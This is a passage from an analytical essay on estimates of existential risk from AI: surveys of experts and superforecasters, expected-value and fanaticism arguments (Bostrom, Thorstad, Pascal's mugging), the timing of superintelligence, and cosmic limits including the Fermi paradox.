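Surveys also differ in how they define catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a single hurricane can cost that much. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST's national security survey, set the threshold at 10 million deaths, and 40% of respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing that many by 2050. We can't infer much about extinction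 from either result, because humanity has survived wars that killed more than 10 million people.

### Experts and superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but most have no particular skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared experts with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

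The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. They were proportionally closer on the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, which the median expert put at 12% and the median superforecaster at about 2%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed these gaps.

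People who share their evidence and trust one another's judgement should usually end up closer together. The experts and the superforecasters may each have had a reason to discount the other group's judgement. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters often start from how often similar things have happened, which works well for elections but gives little guidance about a technology with no close precedent.

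The institute now asks a standing panel of experts, known as LEAP, about the future of AI. The experts disagree widely about progress as well as danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one question in which a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, while another quarter gave 30%.

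In late spring 2026, the institute also asked about AI killing at least a tenth of the world's people. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's polling the best attempt its writers know of to determine whether AI will kill us all. The writers' own answer is "probably not", but they find the odds disturbingly high.

Some of the panel's results are easy to misread. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. An update to *Introducing LEAP* explains that the institute first reported this as though the experts had given rapid progress a 23% chance, but changed the wording after criticism. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to disagree, would also have answered 23%.

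### Machines with experiences

Most surveys are about what AI will do to people, but Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts whether computers could have experiences of their own. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that this is possible in principle, a 50% chance that someone will have created such a system by 2050, and a 65% chance by 2100.

Respondents also expected the number of such systems to grow quickly. If the first one appears by 2040, the median respondent thought that within five years these systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. Respondents disagreed about whether the systems' lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. Creating such minds could therefore add greatly to a very good future or a very bad one.

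Seth would consider the 90% much too high, since he thinks consciousness probably requires life. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. They found many participants through research groups on the subject, and 18 of the 67 were digital minds researchers. People who think a conscious computer is impossible are unlikely to choose that career.

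Caviola and Saad cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers that also found a median of 50% by 2050, so their choice of experts may not have distorted that figure much. But members of the American public gave the same answer. Perhaps the public is well informed, or perhaps nobody has much evidence and 2050 is a natural date to guess.

### Why the mean and the median differ

The mean of the extinction estimates is usually much higher than the median, because a few people give very high answers and nobody can go below zero. Suppose that eleven people give these probabilities of extinction:

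0%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 1%, **1%**, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 60%

The median answer is 1% and the mean is 10%. Without the most worried person's answer, the mean would fall to 5%. If that person had answered 93% instead, the mean would rise to 13%. The median would stay at 1% in both cases.

The median describes a typical respondent and ignores how extreme the others are. The mean is the probability you should adopt if you think each of the eleven is equally likely to be right. Neither is the correct summary, and neither is suitable as it stands if you think the people at one end know more or have made a mistake. The choice matters a great deal to anyone who multiplies the probability by the size of the loss.

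In AI researchers' survey answers from 2023, the median estimate of the risk was 5% and the mean was 16%. Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagreed. The standard deviation of their answers, a measure of spread, was 23 percentage points.

### Who answers

Between 85% and 90% of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not take part. If worried people were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried researchers are. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping their invitations vague and offering $50 to people who might not otherwise have replied. They looked for signs that respondents had unusual opinions and found none that would change the results much.

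AI Impacts finds researchers to survey through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that these companies' staff are therefore probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, although they know the most about the newest systems.

Survey answers can differ greatly when the respondents are people who chose to attend an event because of its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean for AI researchers in 2023.

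Interviews with insiders are also subject to selection bias. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Both spoke in a video series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which says that it approached people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed.

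The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university answered between 60% and 80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. An average leaves out the third group because they gave no number, so it makes experts look more certain than they are.

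Surveying language models instead of people doesn't avoid these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. Their median answer matched that of the researchers in 2024, and their answers varied much less than people's. But many of the models were trained on much the same text, which probably included articles about these surveys. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence, and their answers should count as far fewer than 241 separate opinions.

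### Whether anyone can forecast this

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked, and recent ones have often underestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated that it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. That estimate already looks too long. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, though mathematicians still have to check much of this work.

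AI Impacts' respondents have also repeatedly brought forward the date by which they expect machines to be able to do every task better than people. They gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061 in the first survey, then by 2060, 2047 and 2042 in later ones. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so when estimates keep getting earlier, the first ones were probably too late.

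The superforecasters in the tournament were more surprised by AI's progress than the experts were, and they also gave lower chances of extinction. This is some reason to trust the experts more, but a weak one, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

No one has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were usually settled within a year or two, so they could learn from their mistakes. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Human survival to 2100 would be only very weak evidence in favour of the superforecasters, by a ratio of about 1.03 to 1, because the experts in the tournament gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%.

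We can't use these surveys to decide whether the risk is 0.4%, 3% or 18%, but they give us reason to doubt that it is negligible. About half of the AI researchers who answered in 2024 put it at 10% or more, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260. Anyone who thinks the true figure is one in a million needs a good explanation of why both groups are so badly wrong.

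## When a small probability of an existential outcome outweighs the rest

Someone who thinks AI has only a small chance of destroying humanity might still have good reason to treat that chance as more important than anything else. The usual argument is that humanity's future could be so large that slightly reducing the chance of losing it matters more than a guaranteed benefit to people alive today.

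### The argument in steps

In 1984 Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, but he considered the difference between the two wars much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so a war without survivors would prevent nearly all of human history.

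*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates how many people could live in the future. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for a billion years, each for about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives, or ten thousand trillion. The estimate rises to as many as 10^52 if people settle other worlds and most minds run on computers.

The argument then goes as follows:

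1. If humanity avoids extinction, an enormous number of people could live good lives.
2. Those lives matter as much as ours, even though the people don't exist yet and may never exist.
3. A chance of a good outcome is worth the value of that outcome multiplied by its probability.
4. We can do things now that reduce the probability of extinction, and we can estimate by how much.

Suppose a government can fund only one of two projects. The first will certainly save a billion lives. The second will reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, say from 10% to 9.9999%. If 10^16 lives are at stake, the second project saves 10^16 × 10^−6, or ten billion, lives in expectation, ten times as many as the first. But there is a 999,999 in a million chance that it will make no difference, in which case the government will have let a billion people die without saving anyone in return.

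Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should usually try to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok" and offers it only as a rule of thumb because we have other moral aims too.

Bostrom (2003) had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier. *Astronomical Waste* estimated that each second's delay in settling nearby galaxies loses at least ten trillion potential lives. Even so, he argued that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of just one billion is ten million, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

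Many people reject the second step because they think we should make people's lives go well but have no similar duty to create more people. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of those alive at the time. Reducing the risk by one in a million would then save about 8,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation, and the government should choose the project that saves a billion.

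### How long humanity would have to survive

The figure of 10^16 lives also assumes that humanity will last a billion years if it survives the danger in question. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that such calculations leave out the other dangers humanity will face and how populations grow and shrink. Thorstad also objects that they treat a reduction in risk during one period as a reduction in the total risk for all time.

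In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates how the value of humanity's future depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose each century of human existence is worth *v*, and humanity has the same probability *r* of going extinct in every century. We count a century's value only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) for this century, plus *v*(1 − *r*)^2 for the next, and so on, which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The whole future is therefore worth 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century, and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

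Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The probability of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, a total of *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to our chance of reaching a future worth five centuries. If it is 2%, the same cut adds 0.2 percentage points to our chance of reaching a future worth fifty centuries. Both gains are worth a tenth of a century, and removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

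This would change the government's decision. With a 20% risk in every century, reducing this century's risk by one in a million would add five millionths of a century to humanity's expected future. Even if each century held ten billion lives, ten times as many as in Bostrom's calculation, the expected gain would be 50,000 lives, so the project that is certain to save a billion would be far better.

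Future centuries may be worth more than ours, because there may be more people and they may live better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. If the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one, and the twentieth is twenty times as valuable, then cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed, the same cut is worth about 60 times as much as the present century. If the risk were only 0.2%, cutting it by a tenth would be worth about 75 million times as much as the present century. Growth therefore helps the argument most if humanity is already fairly safe.

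If value grew by more than 25% per century forever, the expected value of the future would be infinite even with a 20% risk of existential catastrophe each century. Thorstad replies that such growth could not last. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

### Whether the danger will pass

The result changes completely if humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He thought civilisations become able to destroy themselves before they learn to control their new powers, and that those that survive this period may be safe afterwards.

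Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every century after that. If humanity survived this century, it could expect to last about a million more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, would raise the probability of reaching that future by two percentage points, adding an expected 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 centuries. That is 200,000 times what the same cut would add if the risk stayed at 20% every century.

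The dangerous period also has to be short. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show what the same cut is worth, in centuries, for different lengths of the dangerous period:

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk of 1 in 1,000 | Later risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 8,192 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2,684 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 288 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving, so making the first century a little safer achieves very little. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces this danger for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. The second faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

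One reason to expect the risk to fall is that humanity may become more prudent, patient and united. Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, hopes it will. Thorstad replies that this could help, but not enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would be protecting at most twenty times as many people as before. That would give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, but the risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of twenty.

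Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, they gain less from each extra thing they buy and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this can eventually push existential risk towards zero if societies divide their spending in the best way. Thorstad objects that they often don't, since every country would rather let others pay for protecting the world. The model also treats consumption as the main cause of danger, while the worst risks come from new technology. Even safety technology can be dangerous. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

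Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could escape a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Distance would give better protection once people lived around many stars, but that is thousands of years away. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of the subject but also suspects that humanity won't last unless it finds "a real game-changer".

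AI is the most plausible candidate for reducing existential risk. A superintelligence with suitable goals could watch for engineered diseases, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) leaves this possibility aside and claims only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak. This is a large gap, since many of the people he is answering expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it safe.

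But a risk of one in a million per century is extremely low. Ord's estimate for natural risks alone is a hundred times higher. If the total risk only fell to that level, the gain would be 200 centuries instead of 20,000. An AI guardian would also have to stay reliable for about a hundred million years. Like Tegmark's benevolent dictator, it might make mistakes that nobody could correct.

However, even a small chance that the risk will fall can make reducing it now valuable. If there is a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after this century, cutting today's risk by a tenth is worth about 200 centuries. Thorstad's objection succeeds only if we are nearly certain that the risk will stay high. But the less likely the risk is to fall, the more the argument depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous value.

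### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

That kind of multiplication can lead to absurd decisions. Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with a story called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a much larger reward the next day. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But if he gives it a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, the mugger can claim magical powers and promise something worth more than a quadrillion wallets. Pascal always chooses the option with the higher expected value, so he hands over his wallet.

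Pascal could say that he finds larger promises harder to believe. This helps only if the probability he assigns to a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and the mugger can promise a million times as much by adding a few words.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem doesn't depend on strange promises. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Then he offers a hundred years, with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each exchange looks sensible because you get ten times as many years for a tiny extra risk. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly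 die that night.

You can accept every exchange, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Or you can refuse one of them, which they call timid, because you would turn down any reward, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only other option is to say each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first. Few people find this believable, since it means A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

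Recklessness, as Beckstead and Thomas use the term, is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that for any certain good, even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives an example closer to charity. You can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save someone from dying of malaria, or give it to researchers who want to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The researchers will almost certainly fail, but success could allow infinitely many happy lives. Giving them the money has the higher expected value even if their chance of success is one in 10^100.

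### The cost of avoiding fanaticism

Wilkinson admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century scientists d'Alembert and Buffon proposed versions of this, as have several philosophers since. Pascal could then keep his wallet, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose we ignore any chance below one in a million. If a million laboratories each run an experiment with a one-in-two-million chance of starting a deadly pandemic, each laboratory can ignore its own risk, even though the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic is about 39%.

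Another option is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that adding more good lives eventually makes almost no difference. We could then refuse the devil's tickets once their prizes came close to that limit. But with such a limit, what we should do now may depend on how many good lives people have already lived.

Suppose *n* billion good lives over the whole of history are worth *n*/(*n* + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. We can either add one billion good lives for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 1,000 billion. The certain billion is about nine times better if there have been no good lives before, but the gamble is about five times better if there have already been 1,000 billion. The two options are equal at exactly 100 billion. Very roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so we might have to find out how many ancient Egyptians had good lives before we could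 decide. Wilkinson develops this objection from one of Parfit's.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas point out that extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they add up. If there were such a limit, creating billions more miserable lives would hardly matter in a world that already contained a great deal of suffering.

Wilkinson also argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a reason to doubt the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong, but they aren't much evidence that it's right. If we know we misjudge small probabilities,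 we also have reason to be careful with any argument that relies on one.

We can't avoid the problem by being unsure which theory is correct. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we give a reckless theory any chance of being true and weigh theories by expected value, we have to act recklessly, because the enormous values in the reckless theory make up for its small chance of being right.

None of these positions is comfortable, and it seems reasonable to be unsure which is best. They differ most when probabilities are extremely small. A limit on value can also matter at larger probabilities, as the example of the ancient Egyptians shows, but one does not need to be a fanatic to think a 10% chance of losing everything is worth reducing.

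### When the estimate may be wrong

If an analysis gives a disaster an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be much larger, so the estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010, as Bostrom describes in his paper on existential risk.

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that they have made a crucial mistake, and that if they have, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the overall risk. This is a thousand times the risk they calculated, so nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Checking for mistakes would do more to settle whether the experiment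 is safe than calculating the original figure more precisely.

Bostrom compares this to a cave that looks empty but might contain a hungry lion. The cave may be safe, but entering it is still risky for someone who can't tell. The same reasoning makes it hard to dismiss Pascal's mugger by giving his story a probability of one in 10^30, because hardly any argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

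Errors also affect estimates of how much good an action will do. Suppose a donor thinks a gift to AI safety research has three chances in a billion of preventing extinction. The gift might also cause extinction, for instance by helping a careless company build a powerful system sooner. It is worthwhile on balance if the chance of that is two in a billion, but harmful if the chance is four in a billion. With 10^16 lives at stake, an error of one in a billion changes the expected result by ten million lives in either direction, and nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

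A huge possible benefit also magnifies the error in a weak estimate, so it doesn't make the estimate useful. A donor who can't tell whether a gift is more likely to help or to harm shouldn't expect much from it, however many future lives are at stake. Such an estimate becomes useful when there is good evidence that an action helps more than it harms.

### Whether AI is a long shot

Typical survey estimates of the danger from AI range from a few chances in a thousand to one in ten, which is far too high for Pascal's mugging to be a good comparison. People regularly insure their homes against less likely events without being considered fanatical.

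The case for reducing risks of this size can also rest on benefits to people alive today. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 80 million of them. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to present people alone. A government could therefore reject fanaticism, doubt that humanity will last long, and still have good reason to spend heavily on AI safety.

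One person's effect on a risk can be tiny even when a group's is large. Suppose 10,000 researchers working together would reduce the risk by one percentage point, an average of one in a million each. If we ignored every chance below one in 100,000, no researcher would have a reason to take part, although the group could save 80 million people in expectation. Similarly, one vote hardly ever decides an election, but millions of votes do. It makes more sense to ask whether the group's work is likely to help, provided the others really are taking part.

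On these numbers, each researcher would save an average of 8,000 people alive today in expectation. At Wilkinson's price of $2,000 per life, preventing as many deaths from malaria would cost $16 million, so the research could be a good use of money even if we gave no weight to future generations. But the calculation depends on the assumed one percentage point, and nobody knows whether 10,000 researchers would achieve that much, far less, or nothing. The last researcher to join would also probably add less than the average.

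Thinking about the group doesn't help if the whole project is very unlikely to succeed. If a plan would have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction even with everyone's support, its supporters can justify it only by appealing to enormous numbers of future lives, and all the problems of fanaticism return.

### Small chances of paradise

Expected value calculations treat very good outcomes the same way as very bad ones. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom wrote that a 1% chance of an astronomically large good could be worth an astronomical amount. His later definition of existential catastrophe also includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had. Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence because of a small chance of extinction should therefore also count the chance that a permanent ban would prevent a paradise.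 The chance that superintelligence would lead to vast suffering also counts, in favor of a ban.

In a 2016 paper, the economist Charles Jones argued that richer societies may do best to slow their growth for the sake of safety, because extra spending adds less and less to people's lives while extra years remain valuable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a later model in which Jones works out how long a society should use an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In this model, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls, and society should accept much more risk if AI also helps people live longer.

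A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's incomes is worth 5, death is worth 0, and AI will either make everyone a hundred times richer or kill them all. If every doubling of income adds about 0.7 to the value of a year, being a hundred times richer adds about 4.6, for a total of 9.6. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival is above 5/9.6, or about 52%, so people should accept a risk of death of up to about 48%.

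But most of us probably wouldn't gain that much from a hundredth house. If extra income could never add more than 1 to the value of a year of life, that value would be at most 6, and people should accept a risk of no more than about 17%. If AI also doubled the length of their remaining lives, the total value would double to 12 and the highest acceptable risk would rise to 58%. Longer life makes such a difference because the example assumes that people don't tire of extra years as they do of extra possessions.

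These limits leave out future generations. People who take future generations into account should usually accept less risk, because humanity could last far longer than any person and so has more to lose. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The head of an AI company might therefore take a risk that makes sense for the people alive today but not for humanity as a whole.

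### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive now. He argues that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive will die anyway if nothing changes. He assumes people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, instead of never, increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which means any risk below about 97%.

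That figure depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of one in three. The comparison with never launching is also misleading if people can wait until the system is safer, as Bostrom later discusses.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and would fall to 15% with ten years of safety work. If we launch now, people can expect 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. In Bostrom's basic model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so about 22% would die during a ten-year wait. People could then expect about 936 years, including those lived during the wait, so launching now would be better. If the same safety work took one year, they could expect about 1,162 years, so waiting would be better.

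However, one in 40 is a high yearly death rate. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about one person in 130 each year. The model also spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people who will die soon are old. At roughly the real rate, about 8% of people would die during a ten-year wait, and those alive now could expect roughly 1,100 years of life, almost as many as if we launched at once. The model therefore considerably overstates how much most people would lose by waiting.

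In Bostrom's model, people who care less about the distant future have more reason to wait, because the centuries they might gain count for less. People who are old or seriously ill have more reason to hurry. There is also more reason to launch early if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after a superintelligent system first exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

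If other medical advances greatly slowed ageing, waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom says a delay of 50 years might then make sense, but he does not estimate how likely such advances are. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret military projects, or let better computer chips build up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends.

Olle Häggström says in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom is arguing for faster AI development, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does mostly favour moving quickly, but only on the assumption that we are trying to benefit existing people. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he has left out other important considerations needed to decide on the best timing.

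The most important of these is future generations. In the example, the ten-year wait raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 85%. If the future could last for a million centuries, those five percentage points add an expected 50,000 centuries, while the delay takes up a tenth of one century. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that people who care about the total number of good lives should always put safety before speed, while those who care mainly about existing people have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age.

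## How uncertainty about the universe changes the stakes

The argument that a small chance of extinction can outweigh everything else depends on how large humanity's future could be. Bostrom's highest estimates assume that people could settle a great many other worlds and that nobody else has settled them first. Either assumption might be wrong, and the stars we see might even be part of a computer simulation.

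### How much of the universe anyone could reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion is getting faster. Gravity holds our galaxy together with 54 others in the Local Group, but it can't hold more distant galaxies, which are moving away from us. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This region, which the paper calls the "affectable universe", contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Since nothing travels faster than light, no technology that fits known physics could take anyone to the rest.

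Spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies than light does. A craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could get a tenth as far. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. Most of the matter within reach might also be useless. Ord notes that about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which we hardly know how to interact with, or very thin gas between galaxies.

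About three galaxies become unreachable every year, only one in 5 billion of those still within reach. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and waiting a billion years about 20%. If a year's delay improved humanity's chance of surviving by more than one in 5 billion, it would be worth the loss. This supports Bostrom's earlier claim that people who care about the total number of future lives should put safety before speed.

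Ord's limit is based on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps the same density as space grows. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if that density stays constant. If *w* is below −1, the expansion will eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and the future will be shorter than Ord's figures suggest. If *w* is above −1/3, there is no limit to how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. Estimates available to Ord in 2021 put *w* within about 10% of −1.

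A civilisation that survived its early dangers would run out of new galaxies to reach long before it ran out of time. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that no civilisation could last forever in any kind of universe, but they put the physical limit at more than 10^50 years.

### Why nobody else seems to be here

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. According to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), a civilisation with starships could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, and its disc is about 10 billion years old. If such civilisations were common, one of them should have arrived by now.

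People have proposed many explanations for why we see no alien civilisations. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that civilisations can't keep growing exponentially. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggest that alien civilisations may be asleep, waiting for the universe to cool. Erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that waited could do far more computing with the same fuel. Other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help.

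These explanations have to apply to nearly every civilisation. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have arisen in our galaxy, and each had a 99% chance of dying out, falling asleep or staying at home. The chance that all 1,000 did one of these things is about 0.004%.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that our failure to see alien civilisations may need no special explanation. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as how many stars form each year and how often life begins on a suitable planet. They use a single best guess for each factor, which can be very misleading when the factors are uncertain. For example, suppose we think it equally likely that life begins on one suitable planet in a thousand or on one in 10^30. The average of the two is about one in 2,000, which would make life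 common in a galaxy with billions of suitable planets. Yet there is a 50% chance that the true rate is one in 10^30, in which case life almost certainly began nowhere else in the galaxy.

Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a civilisation arising around a given star is the product of nine factors. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is about 3.7 × 10^−44.

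Now suppose we pick each factor at random between 0 and 0.2, multiply the nine numbers, and repeat this many times. In some rounds several factors are very small, and three factors of 0.01 instead of 0.1 make the result a thousand times smaller. The galaxy is empty in 21.45% of the rounds. The average number of civilisations is still 100 because a few rounds produce very crowded galaxies, but the median is only about nine.

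For the real galaxy, the greatest uncertainty is about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues think that its probability could lie anywhere in a range of about 200 orders of magnitude. Their estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy have a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. They then adjust the chance that we are alone for different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in our galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
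|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The range of 200 orders of magnitude is the researchers' own judgement, and it strongly affects the results. When they instead recombined estimates that other scientists had published for each factor, they found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Even a 10% chance is far too high for the silence to be a great mystery. The last row of the table also assumes that we would have noticed any settlers.

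### Whether the silence is a warning

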